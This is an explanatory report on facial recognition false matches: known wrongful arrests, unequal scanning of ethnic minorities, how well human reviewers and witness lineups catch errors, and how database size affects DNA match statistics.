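The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office was looking for a car thief and had supermarket video. A facial recognition search returned Jalil Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) reports that he spent more than 50 days in jail, while the ACLU's complaint gives the time as nearly three months. Prosecutors dropped all the charges in May 2026.

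The press identifies the third man only as "Nick". He is a 38-year-old father whose arrest cost him $45,000 and led to a court-ordered separation from his daughter, according to *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026). A judge ordered the authorities to erase the record of the case, but a police report survived. The arrest came out of a child-sex sting, and Nick and his family called the arrest "life-ruining" in an interview for *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026).

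Much of the harm to Dillon and Nick came from the accusation itself. A person can explain a dismissed fraud charge to an employer, but being suspected of child abuse may damage their reputation for years.

### Hours in custody

Robert Williams's arrest in January 2020 was the first American case of false identification to attract national attention. Someone had stolen from a watch shop more than a year earlier. Software used by the Michigan State Police matched the shop's footage to Williams's driver's licence photograph, according to Digital Trends' *ACLU files complaint against Detroit police for false facial recognition test*. Detroit police showed a witness a set of photographs that included his, then arrested him and held him for about 30 hours. He later said, "My daughters can't unsee me being handcuffed."

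Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. The woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. Woodruff spent 11 hours in detention.

Police chiefs' documents had recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of Britain's Police National Database as of November 2025. That record did not last long. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that retrospective facial recognition was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. This appears to be Alvi Choudhury, 26, whom police arrested for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after the software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. (Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, dates the arrest to February.)

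One arrest can't show that the software is biased, but this one fits the earlier calculation from the Cognitec test, in which Asian men accounted for more than two thirds of the searches that returned an innocent person.

### Stops, shop bans and unseen candidate lists

A person falsely matched by a live camera usually loses a few minutes, as did the six people the Metropolitan Police spoke to in 2024–25. Shaun Thompson's stop near London Bridge in February 2024 was worse. Thompson, who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people away from knife crime, has said that officers held him for at least 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and let him go only after he produced a copy of his passport. He challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in court and lost. The case was a judicial review, which tests whether a public body acted lawfully, so the ruling lets the force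 keep using its cameras but doesn't mean the match was correct.

Shops can harm people in similar ways, with far less oversight. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, after false matches, staff confronted customers, expelled some of them and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, found that the company's safeguards were inadequate and that false positive rates were higher in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. It banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

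Police questioning leaves much less of a trace. Eight months before Dillon's arrest, the investigating officer phoned him and said, "I'm convinced it's you." Dillon denied it, described the long scar on his face and offered to cooperate. According to the ACLU, the officer never recorded the call in the case file. If the investigation had stopped there, the police would have made a frightening accusation against an innocent man, and no official record would have connected it to a false match.

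The mildest harm, and probably the most common, is a small loss of privacy for people wrongly listed as possible matches, whose records an officer may then look at. POST counted 252,798 retrospective searches by UK police in 2024. If 56% of them returned a potential match, as in the police chiefs' documents, then about 142,000 searches that year showed an operator at least one person's face. Some of those people were the right ones, but when a search returns several candidates, at most one of them can be. Nearly all the others suffer no further harm, though Dillon's case also began with a list of possible matches.

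### Unequal exposure and unequal error

A group can suffer more false matches because the software misidentifies its members more often, or because police or shops scan them more often. Both happened at Rite Aid, which used the software mainly in disproportionately non-white communities and had a higher false positive rate in stores serving Black and Asian customers.

As in the Cognitec calculation, the two effects multiply. If a chain scans 60% of shoppers in one community and 20% in another, and its software makes false matches twice as often per scan in the first, shoppers there face six times the risk of a false match. If the false match rates were equal, they would still face three times the risk.

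Figures from South Wales show little beyond who is exposed to scanning. In 2025, officers there used the phone app to scan 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people scanned, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested, according to figures that Big Brother Watch obtained and Bot Mutiny summarises.

| Compared with | Ethnic minority share | How much more often officers scanned ethnic minorities than everyone else |
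|---|---|---|
| Population | 7% | 4.2 times |
| Arrests | 11% | 2.6 times |

Chance can't explain either gap. If ethnic minorities had made up the same share of the 271 people as they did of arrests, there would have been about 30 of them, but there were about 65.

It is debatable whether population or arrests is the fairer comparison. Comparing with population assumes that every resident is equally likely to need identifying. Comparing with arrests accounts for the people police deal with, but if officers arrest some groups too readily, the arrest figures reflect that bias. The ideal comparison would be with everyone who could not or would not identify themselves to an officer, but the published figures don't include that. South Wales Police accept that the numbers raise "concerns about disproportionality" and say they are reviewing their approach.

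None of this measures error. With only 271 people scanned, even a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1% would produce fewer than three false matches a year. In practice, the disparity mostly means that officers photograph and check more people from ethnic minorities, including people the software identifies correctly. That may well be unfair, but more accurate software would not fix it.

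The racial pattern among known American arrests is harder to explain. The ACLU noted at the time that Woodruff was the sixth person known to have reported such an arrest, and that all six were Black. Most of those known today are Black too, although Dillon, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams are white. Higher false match rates for Black people would produce this pattern, but so would police searching for Black suspects more often or databases holding more photographs of Black people. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked algorithms show very small differences between groups, but switching to one of them would not change whom the police search for.

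### How many people police have wrongly arrested

In its July 2026 complaint, the ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States. Nick's case, which came to light in September, would be the 16th. The Federation of American Scientists had counted "at least nine" as of March.

*Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) put the number of known wrongful arrests at seven in April 2024. Two years later, the known total was 14. Police had already made at least nine of those 14 arrests when Wessler counted seven, but some were not yet public, so the increase doesn't mean that police had made twice as many mistakes.

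| Person | Arrest | Time in custody | First public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | February 2019 | 10 days | December 2020 |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit | July 2019 | 3 days | July 2020 |
| Robert Williams, Detroit | January 2020 | About 30 hours | June 2020 |
| Kimberlee Williams, for Maryland police | June 2021 | 6 months | April 2026 |
| Christopher Gatlin, St Louis | August 2021 | 17 months | January 2025 |
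| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | February 2023 | 11 hours | August 2023 |
| Angela Lipps, for Fargo police | July 2025 | 163 days | March 2026 |

(The Federation of American Scientists dates Gatlin's arrest to 2020.)

The ACLU gives the dates of arrest and publication for 12 of the cases, and the median delay between them was nine and a half months. Kimberlee Williams's case was published almost five years after the arrest. These delays cover only cases that have become public, so the true delay is probably longer, and many wrongful arrests from 2026 may still be unknown.

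Some false identifications will never become known, because the people arrested don't find out that facial recognition software supplied their name and so have no reason to report an error. Miami police made 2,500 facial recognition searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. They told fewer than 7% of defendants about the technology, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI.

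The ACLU's list of 15 also leaves out people whose guilt is still in dispute, including Willie Allen Lynch and Francisco Arteaga. Jacksonville detectives arrested Lynch in 2015 over a $50 drug deal after a search in which the software gave the match a low score. Lynch said it was a false match but could not get enough information about the search to challenge it. The AI Incident Database says Arteaga was wrongfully detained for four years in New Jersey after a misidentification.

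For all these reasons, 15 is a minimum, and it can't be turned into an error rate. That would require the number of arrests nationwide that followed a facial recognition lead over the same years, and the outcome of each, but only scattered totals exist. New York police made 2,878 such arrests in their first five years with the technology, and Miami police made 186. It would be meaningless to divide 15 by the combined 3,064 to get a rate of 0.5%, because only one of the 15 arrests happened in either city. Miami's conviction figures can't be used to calculate a rate either, because the 136 or so arrests without a conviction may include open cases, and prosecutors drop charges for many reasons besides innocence.

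At least five of the 15 people lived far from the crime, in another state or hundreds of miles away, and would almost certainly not have been arrested without the search, however careless the officers were afterwards. A Fargo detective, for example, had no other reason to take an interest in a grandmother in Tennessee. Police sometimes object that the count blames software for poor detective work. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Sottile that such cases are usually "a technology and people problem", and he is right that a false match alone doesn't put anyone in jail.

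### Crimes solved, people found and the cost of a miss

Facial recognition has also led to thousands of arrests, and it has some uses that hardly anyone opposes. The Federation of American Scientists reports that police in New Delhi have used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and that aid workers and officials have used it to identify refugee children separated from their families. In South Wales, about one in ten of the officers' scans was for a suspected missing person, and the force used the technology to identify a dead person about once a fortnight. A false match in the search for a missing child also tends to do less harm, since officers can usually tell quickly that they have found the wrong child.

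The arrest totals are weaker evidence of benefit than they look. Police might have found some of the same people anyway, and the totals include wrongful arrests such as Gatlin's, which would have counted as a success for 17 months.

Missed matches also harm people, though they are even harder to count than false matches. In the Cognitec test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would have missed about 71 more suspects in every 1,000 searches for people who were in the database. In every 1,000 searches for people who were not, 27 fewer would have returned an innocent person. Missing 71 suspects is plainly worse if a false candidate only takes up two minutes of an operator's time, but it may not be if false candidates sometimes spend months in jail.

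A false match can also lead police to miss the actual offender, who may then be free to offend again. The ACLU says the case file shows no further work for more than six months after Dillon became the suspect in Jacksonville Beach. The restaurant could have provided older footage of a regular customer, and possibly his mobile ordering account, but according to the complaint, police asked for neither.

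Witnesses also make mistakes without software, and DNA tests have cleared many people whom witnesses had wrongly identified. If witnesses alone are wrong more often than software followed by a careful investigation, banning the software could increase the number of wrongful arrests. This argument is serious, but the known cases don't show whether it is right. In more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases, a witness picked the lookalike from a set of photographs, so the software and the witness were both wrong.

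There is reason to expect software and a witness together to be worse than a witness alone, because software chooses suspects who look like the culprit. Suppose police show a witness six photographs, none of them of the culprit. If the innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five people do, a witness who picks someone will pick the suspect one time in six. If a closer resemblance raises that chance to one in two, the suspect's risk of being wrongly picked triples.

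The software also means that more people can end up in such a set of photographs. Florida's shared police database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driver's licence photographs, so someone with no criminal record and no connection to the area can become a suspect.

A fair comparison would use the same closed cases and count how many innocent people each method identified for every culprit it found. Meanwhile, two American jurisdictions have restricted how police combine facial recognition with photo lineups, rather than restricting the software itself. Under the settlement in Robert Williams's case, Detroit police can no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup, and Indiana has put a similar rule into state law.

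## Whether human checking stops a false match

Police forces that use facial recognition seldom claim that it makes no mistakes. Their main defence is an argument about what people do after the search:

1. A match is only a lead, and officers treat it as one.
2. A trained person compares the faces and rejects the wrong ones.
3. Officers need other evidence before they act.
4. A false match therefore costs some staff time but does innocent people little harm.

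The Major Cities Chiefs Association, a body of American police chiefs, describes human review as "arguably the most important" step. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan et al., 2025) quotes that guidance and says that people who blame wrongful arrests on the software alone misunderstand how police are meant to use it.

The three premises describe what officers are supposed to do, but the harm depends on whether they do it and how well. The conclusion would mostly follow if the premises were true.

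The argument also holds only if the checks are independent. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 30% of false matches, and a second check wrongly confirms 10% of innocent people in general. Out of 1,000 false matches, 300 would get past the reviewer, and if the checks were independent, 30 would get past both. But the 300 are probably the people who look most like the culprit. If the second check also relies on appearance, it might wrongly confirm half of them, and 150 innocent people would get through instead of 30.

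### Examiners choosing from candidate lists

Reviewing a candidate list is harder than checking a passport at a border. Most travellers carry their own passport, so the photograph usually shows the right person, but a candidate list may contain only lookalikes.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which White and colleagues (2015) gave professional facial examiners a probe image and the eight most similar passport photographs from a database of more than a million. The examiners were right about 70% of the time. Passport officers who used face recognition software in their daily work did no better than students, and the examiners beat both groups by about 20 percentage points. A "trained person" may therefore have real skill, or may have a lot of practice and no measurable advantage over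 a student.

Heyer and colleagues (2018) tested Australian government face examiners on lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. With longer lists, the examiners chose the wrong person more often and the right person less often. Faster decisions were more accurate, though this may only mean that easy matches take less time.

The search that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit produced much longer lists, which Merino and colleagues describe from the court documents. Michigan State Police searched about 49 million images with two algorithms, and each returned 243 candidates. An expired driver's licence photograph of Williams came ninth on one list and did not appear on the other. Neither algorithm listed his current licence photograph, which was also in the database. The analyst rated the probe image as poor, but reported several features it shared with the picture of Williams and chose him.

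Those lists gave reason to doubt the match. If Williams had been the thief, both of his photographs should have scored fairly high. Argueta and colleagues cite research suggesting that when one picture of a person ranks first and the others rank far below it, the person in the probe image may not be in the database. A reviewer could check for this in a minute or two without any skill at comparing faces. The check doesn't work if the database has only one picture of the candidate.

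Better software can make reviewing harder. Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared candidate lists from older and newer algorithms and found that, with the newer lists, people were worse at picking the right person when that person was there and worse at rejecting everyone when that person was absent. Newer algorithms fill the list with close lookalikes, while older ones include some people who don't look much like the probe and whom a reviewer can dismiss at a glance.

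A newer algorithm puts the culprit on the list more often, so this is not a reason to go back to old software, but an improved benchmark score can leave the reviewer with a harder task. This matters most to police forces that search without a match threshold. Suppose that in 1,000 non-mated searches, reviewers wrongly choose someone from 30% of the older algorithm's lists and 40% of the newer one's. The newer software then produces 400 false leads instead of 300. With a threshold that limits the false positive identification rate (FPIR) to 0.3%, as in the NIST test, only about three of the 1,000 searches would return anyone, so even a reviewer who accepted every candidate would produce about three false leads. A strict threshold can therefore protect innocent people better than a reviewer can, but it misses more culprits when the images are poor.

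### Small and blurred faces

Merino and colleagues tested how well people compare faces when one picture has low resolution. They showed 320 pairs of mugshots to 100 university students and employees with no training in the task. One picture in each pair was sharp. The researchers had shrunk the other until the eyes were between 5 and 30 pixels apart, then enlarged it again. According to official American guidance, recognition software works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. Half the pairs showed the same man twice, and half showed two different men. The men were Black in half of the pairs and white in the other half.

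The researchers imitated a candidate list by using ArcFace, the open-source recognition model, to select difficult pairs, which were photos of different people with high similarity scores and photos of the same man with low ones. Participants had 15 seconds to answer "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes". In the table's certainty score, a definite answer counts as 1, a "probably" as 0.5 and "unsure" as 0.

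| Pixels between the eyes | People correct, all pairs | People correct, two different men | People's certainty | Software correct, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 57.4% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Even at 30 pixels, participants failed to recognise about a third of the pairs of strangers as different people. Their accuracy fell by 30 percentage points from the largest size to the smallest, but their certainty fell by less than nine. A reviewer's confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to whether they were right.

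Two features of the test can explain why the result at 5 pixels looks worse than guessing. "Unsure" never counted as correct, and the researchers deliberately chose strangers who looked alike and pictures of the same man that looked different.

At resolutions down to 10 pixels, the software did far better than the people. Reviewers this weak would overrule the software's correct answers much more often than they would correct its mistakes. At 5 pixels, people did better than the software, but both did so poorly that nobody should search with such a picture.

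The test does not show how accurate police operators are, since they may have training, more time and sharper pictures. Merino and colleagues mention earlier studies that used better pictures. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 untrained people compared excellent photographs from a single session and got 90% right, but they mistook two strangers for the same person in up to 12% of the non-matching pairs. In the Kent Face Matching Test, the pictures were of good quality but were taken months apart in less controlled conditions, and accuracy fell to 66%. Ordinary changes in someone's appearance can therefore reduce accuracy as much as blur does.

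Norell and colleagues compared 17 forensic experts with 50 students, using stills from surveillance cameras. The experts were right 94% to 99% of the time with the best stills, which is strong evidence that expert review can work, but only 45% to 54% of the time with the worst. However, they became less certain as the pictures got worse, unlike the untrained participants in the 2025 study, whose certainty hardly changed until the pictures reached their smallest size. An expert who says a picture is too poor to judge protects the innocent people on the list.

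Combining the separate judgements of several people also improves accuracy, but Merino and colleagues found no evidence that police do this. In Britain an operator confirms a match and then an investigating officer reviews it. The officer already knows the operator's answer, so the officer's agreement is weaker evidence than a separate judgement would be.

### Why a witness is not a second opinion

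After the review, the other evidence often comes from a witness who picks the suspect from a photo lineup, as happened in more than half of the wrongful arrests the ACLU has counted. An American lineup usually has six photographs, one of the suspect and five of fillers, people the police know to be innocent.

The software chose the suspect for looking like the culprit, and a witness may pick the same person for the same reason, so the two answers are not independent. Location records placing the suspect's phone near the shop would give the police new evidence, because looking like the culprit doesn't make a stranger's phone any more likely to have been there.

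Police can make the problem worse by putting an old photograph of the suspect in the lineup, as they did in the cases of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff. An old photograph may resemble the culprit even if the suspect no longer does.

### The lineup experiment

Argueta and colleagues tested whether searching a larger database makes a witness more likely to pick an innocent suspect. They used police mugshots of adult Black men and randomly chose eight of the men to stand in for culprits. For each of the eight, they used ArcFace to search databases of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images, with his own pictures removed. The most similar face in each search, which the paper's title calls the "non-mated rank-one image", became the innocent suspect.

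The researchers then built four lineups for each target. One contained a different picture of the target, and each of the others contained the lookalike from one of the three databases. All four lineups used the same five fillers, who ranked 21st to 25th in the search of 5,000 images and so also resembled the target, but less closely.

The witnesses were 104 Notre Dame students. Each studied a photograph of a target, then sorted eight pictures into those that showed him and those that did not. They had to sort the pictures correctly before continuing. This took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, the student saw the six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the target. Students could change their minds but could not go back to an earlier picture. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Each student did this for six targets.

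| Suspect in the lineup | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Average confidence of those who picked someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target himself | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

Students picked the innocent suspect more than twice as often with the largest database as with either smaller one. They picked someone in 62.5% of those lineups, close to the 69.6% when the target was present.

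In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect would get about one pick in six, or 17%. The lookalike got 20% of the picks with each of the two smaller databases and 32% with the largest. So the search of 24,000 images roughly doubled an innocent suspect's risk of being picked compared with a fair lineup.

The results also allow a rough estimate of how much a witness's choice is worth as evidence. By Bayes' rule in its odds form,

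Odds after the pick = odds before × (rate of picking a guilty suspect ÷ rate of picking an innocent one)

Witnesses picked the real culprit about 6.7 times as often as a lookalike found among 500 images (54.9 ÷ 8.2), but only about 2.7 times as often as one found among 24,000 (54.9 ÷ 20.2). If the software's first candidate is the culprit in 40% of searches and the police put that person in a lineup, a witness's pick raises the chance of guilt to 82% with the small database but only to 64% with the large one. With the large database, an officer who relied on the match and the witness would arrest an innocent person more than one time in three. If a database were so large that witnesses picked the lookalike as often as the real culprit, the ratio would be 1 and the pick would not change the chance of guilt.

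The experiment was small, so its numbers are less reliable than its reasoning. The counts imply that only 52 of the students saw the 24,000-image lineups, two each, and that they picked the lookalike 21 times in 104. At the rate for 5,000 images, they would have picked it nine times. The 24,000-image lineups had six targets, each with one lookalike who appeared about 17 times, so a single very close lookalike could account for most of the 12 extra picks. The researchers' statistical test put the probability of such a difference arising by chance below 1%, but it counted picks of the same lookalike as separate evidence.

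The increase was also uneven. Enlarging the database from 500 images to 5,000 barely changed the students' picks, even though the average similarity score between lookalike and target rose across the three database sizes, from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41. Argueta and colleagues expect a larger effect in police databases, which can hold tens of millions of images. That is plausible, because larger databases contain closer lookalikes, but the study tested too few sizes to estimate how large the effect would be.

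The evidence on confidence is weaker still. Argueta and colleagues conclude that a larger database makes witnesses more confident in their mistakes. Students who picked someone were significantly more confident with the 24,000-image database than with the 5,000-image one, but not significantly more confident than with the 500-image one. The averages also don't show how confident students were when they picked the lookalike, because they include students who picked fillers, and fillers were about two thirds of the picks in the largest condition.

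All the targets were Black men. The witnesses were students whose race the researchers did not record, although people are often worse at telling apart faces of another race. The students' task was in some ways easier than a real witness's, because they had studied several clear photographs a few minutes earlier and had not just been through a crime. But real witnesses may be more careful, because their mistakes could send someone to jail.

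Police could make the lineup fairer by using fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does, such as other high-ranking faces from the same search. The suspect would then no longer stand out, but the witness would have a harder choice, and one of the fillers might be the culprit.

Indiana took a simpler approach in a law that took effect in 2026. Police who have used facial recognition to identify a suspect "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" that the suspect committed the crime. The settlement in Robert Williams's case puts a similar condition on lineups in Detroit. Requiring the other evidence first matters because a witness who has picked someone from a lineup may afterwards remember that person's face instead of the culprit's.

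The American Psychological Association's guidelines recommend that police have evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup. Whether a match counts as such evidence remains open. In Indiana, it doesn't count on its own. The wording Argueta and colleagues quote doesn't specify how strong the other evidence must be, so a weak link, such as living in the same city, might be enough for some officers. They add that no federal law deals with the question.

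### What officers do with a match

HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published its inspection of retrospective facial recognition (RFR) in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, which summarises the Guardian's coverage, inspectors found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". The defence of the technology depends on that rule. The inspectors also found that some investigators did not make enough other enquiries before acting on a possible match, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the result and took inappropriate action.

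The inspectors also found that, earlier in the process, some users uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the same inspection, adds that police did not always record their searches. Without a record, neither a supervisor nor a defence lawyer can find out later why someone became a suspect.

The workload may make careful checking difficult. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is about 215,600 searches with possible matches to check, or about 590 a day across all forces.

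The inspection contradicts the claim that officers always treat a match as a lead, but the published extracts refer to "some investigators" and don't show how common this failure is. Pete Fussey, the researcher who observed London's live trials, told the Guardian that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, and that the report gave examples of investigators accepting the computer's suggestions without further checks. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said that police remained committed to using the technology responsibly.

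Inspectors also said that the lack of a comprehensive law governing the technology makes it harder for forces to know what safeguards they need. A week before their report was published, the Home Office announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). If the law required forces to record each search and the evidence that supported any later arrest, the watchdog could at least count the failures.

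American officers have also skipped this step. For a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025, MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer examined documents from 23 police departments that kept detailed records of their facial recognition use. In 15 of those departments, across 12 states, officers had arrested people identified by the software despite having no independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of the 15 had policies requiring such evidence. In one report, police described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

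The reporters could examine only departments that kept and released good records, so the 65% figure does not describe all American forces. Some of the people arrested without other evidence may also have been guilty. But the investigation directly tests the third premise and shows that a written policy is not enough to make it true. Merino and colleagues, who cite the investigation, note that in the known wrongful arrests, police often failed to check alibis or collect key evidence.

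New York has a similar gap between rule and practice. Police there ran about 26,000 facial recognition searches and skipped a supervisor's check in about 8,700 of them, or one in three, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). It isn't known how many false matches those checks would have caught. Some errors take no expertise to catch, however. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes the arrest of Trevis Williams in April 2025 over an incident of public lewdness. Williams says that he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and that the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6. Checking the witness's description could reveal that eight-inch difference, which a face comparison can't show.

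Human checking can also create a mistake the software did not make. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London compared Warren Rajah's face with a picture on a phone, took his shopping from him and told him to leave. The alert was for someone else. Sainsbury's and Facewatch, the company that supplies the system, both blamed human error. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of himself to confirm that he was not on the watchlist.

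In Cardiff, the discount chain B&M told Byron Long he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods, although CCTV confirmed he had paid for the only thing he took on that visit, a packet of cat treats. Facewatch again said the technology had not failed.

That may be correct in both cases, and if so, neither would count as a false match in a test of the software. But a company that offers human checking as the safeguard can't reasonably leave human mistakes out of the system's error rate, because it makes no difference to the customer whether the mistake came from the camera, the watchlist or the guard.

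### Where checks catch false matches

Live facial recognition provides the clearest evidence that people stop false matches. In the London trials that Fussey and Murray observed, officers dismissed 16 alerts after looking at the pictures, and identity checks later proved another 14 wrong. If all 16 dismissals were correct, officers spotted 16 of the 30 known errors by eye, or 53%. In the Metropolitan Police's figures for 2024–25, officers did not stop four of the ten people the system wrongly flagged. If they left those four alone because they saw the mistake, officers caught 20 of 40 errors by eye across the two sets of figures.

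Comparing the faces caught about half of the errors, and a conversation or an identity document resolved the rest. This second check works because it doesn't rely on the face. A passer-by may look exactly like someone on the watchlist, but their bank card or driving licence will still have a different name on it. However, officers can only make this check by stopping an innocent person, and Shaun Thompson's stop of at least 20 minutes shows that this can go badly.

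CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) reports that a person also reviewed every alert in Western Australia's live trial. To judge that review, one would need to know how many of the nine wrong alerts the reviewer caught before officers approached anyone.

For retrospective searches, the best evidence is the small number of leads and arrests that follow a large number of possible matches. In a joint review of retrospective searching by Scottish police, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches (2%), 57 from the Police National Database and 24 from the national database of child abuse images. If the software returned possible matches in 74% of searches, as in the later British figures, reviewers would have received nearly 3,000 lists of candidates and rejected all but 81.

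This suggests that Scottish operators do not simply accept whatever the software returns, but it doesn't show that they choose correctly. Some of the 81 may have been wrong, some of the rejected candidates may have been culprits, and the software may have returned fewer possible matches in Scotland than the calculation assumes. A force could reduce its leads to 2% by rejecting candidates at random. To measure how well the reviewers did, someone would have to establish who was in the pictures.

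The national figures support the defence more strongly. Suppose that in half of the 215,600 British searches with a possible match, every candidate was innocent. If one in 1,000 of those searches had led to an arrest, police would have wrongly arrested about 108 people in a year. The public knows of one such arrest in that period, Alvi Choudhury's. Even if there were really 20, British checks would be stopping all but a tiny fraction of false matches before an arrest. This calculation leaves out people whom police only questioned, and gaps in police records make the true number of arrests uncertain. But it still gives good reason to think that searching large databases does not inevitably lead to cases like the American ones.

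The timing of the independent check probably matters more than the reviewer's skill at comparing faces. In a live deployment, officers can check someone's identity within minutes and before any arrest. After a retrospective search, the suspect may be hundreds of miles away, and the first independent check may come only when a lawyer obtains bank records, as happened in Angela Lipps's case after she had spent months in jail. Those records and the evidence of Trevis Williams's height both existed before the arrests. Police can often find such evidence before they apply for a warrant by making a few phone calls or waiting a short time.

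## False matches in DNA, fingerprint and number-plate searches

The formula that links false matches to database size is not specific to faces, so DNA and fingerprint searches could lead police to suspect innocent people in the same way. Police have used these searches for much longer than face searches, and courts and official inquiries have examined some of the mistakes closely. Number-plate cameras work differently, but police often act on their alerts within minutes.

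### What a DNA match probability means

A DNA profile records how many times short sequences repeat at certain places in a person's DNA, called markers. Laboratories estimate how common each result is in a population and multiply the frequencies to get the random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would have the same profile. If one person in ten has the result found at each of six markers, and the markers vary independently, one person in a million has all six. With 13 markers, long the American standard, the probability is often about one in a quadrillion, according to Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010).

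If 1 in 1.1 million people have a particular DNA profile, about nine people in a population of 10 million have it, and at most one of them left the sample. The random match probability, here 1 in 1.1 million, is therefore not the chance that a matching person is innocent, though it is easy to misread that way.

In 1972 someone sexually assaulted and murdered Diana Sylvester, a nurse, in her San Francisco apartment. Police reopened the case in 2003 and found an old slide with sperm on it, but the sample had deteriorated so much that the laboratory could read only five and a half markers. California required at least seven for a database search, so the laboratory also used inconclusive readings. The search covered 338,000 convicted sex offenders and violent criminals and returned one name, John Puckett, who was then about 70.

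At Puckett's trial in 2008, an analyst testified that the profile would occur in about 1 in 1.1 million white Americans. The judge barred Puckett's lawyers from telling the jury that police had found him through a database, or that multiplying 1 in 1.1 million by 338,000 gives about one in three. The jury convicted him. Clarke's *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA "Match" Statistics* quotes a juror, Joe Deluca, as saying that the one-in-three figure "would have changed a lot of things."

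Puckett may well have been guilty. In 1977 a court had convicted him of raping two women and sexually assaulting a third, and all three testified at his murder trial. But none of the 26 fingerprints in the apartment was his, and the jury never heard about the original suspect, who had attacked another woman four blocks away two weeks before the murder. Puckett died before a court could hear his appeal.

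The one-in-three figure is slightly too high. Dividing 338,000 by 1.1 million gives 0.31, which is the average number of chance matches in a search of that size. The probability of at least one is 26%, or about one in four. Some chance matches would have done no harm, since police would quickly have ruled out anyone born after 1972.

### Does a database search weaken the evidence?

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, proposed in 1996 that experts multiply the random match probability by the number of profiles searched. The result, called the database match probability, was one in three for Puckett. Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database*, argued instead that a search makes the DNA evidence slightly stronger, because it also rules out everyone in the database who doesn't match.

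An invented example shows why this is right. Suppose a million men could have committed the murder, all equally likely to have done it, and the 338,000 men in the database are among them.

| What police did | Other men not ruled out | Chance matches expected among them | Probability that the matching man is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested one man, who matched | 999,999 | 0.91 | 52% |
| Searched 338,000 men, of whom one matched | 662,000 | 0.60 | 62% |

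The search raises the probability by ten percentage points to 62%, which is still far from proof. If other evidence had already made one man as likely as not to be the killer, the same DNA match would raise the odds that he was to about 1.1 million to one. A DNA match is just as strong when it comes from a database search, but cases that begin with such a search are often weak because there is little other evidence.

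Another statistician, Stockmarr, concluded in 1999 that a search does weaken the evidence. According to *The Evidential Value in the DNA Database Search Controversy* (2003), both sides used likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, but they compared different hypotheses. Balding and Donnelly asked whether the matching man was the source, and Stockmarr asked whether anyone in the database was. In the example, a single match is only about 3.3 times as probable if the source is in the database as if he is not. But the starting odds that he is in the database are 338 to 662, much better than the odds for any one man. Multiplying the ratio by the starting odds gives odds of 1.66 to 1, or 62% again.

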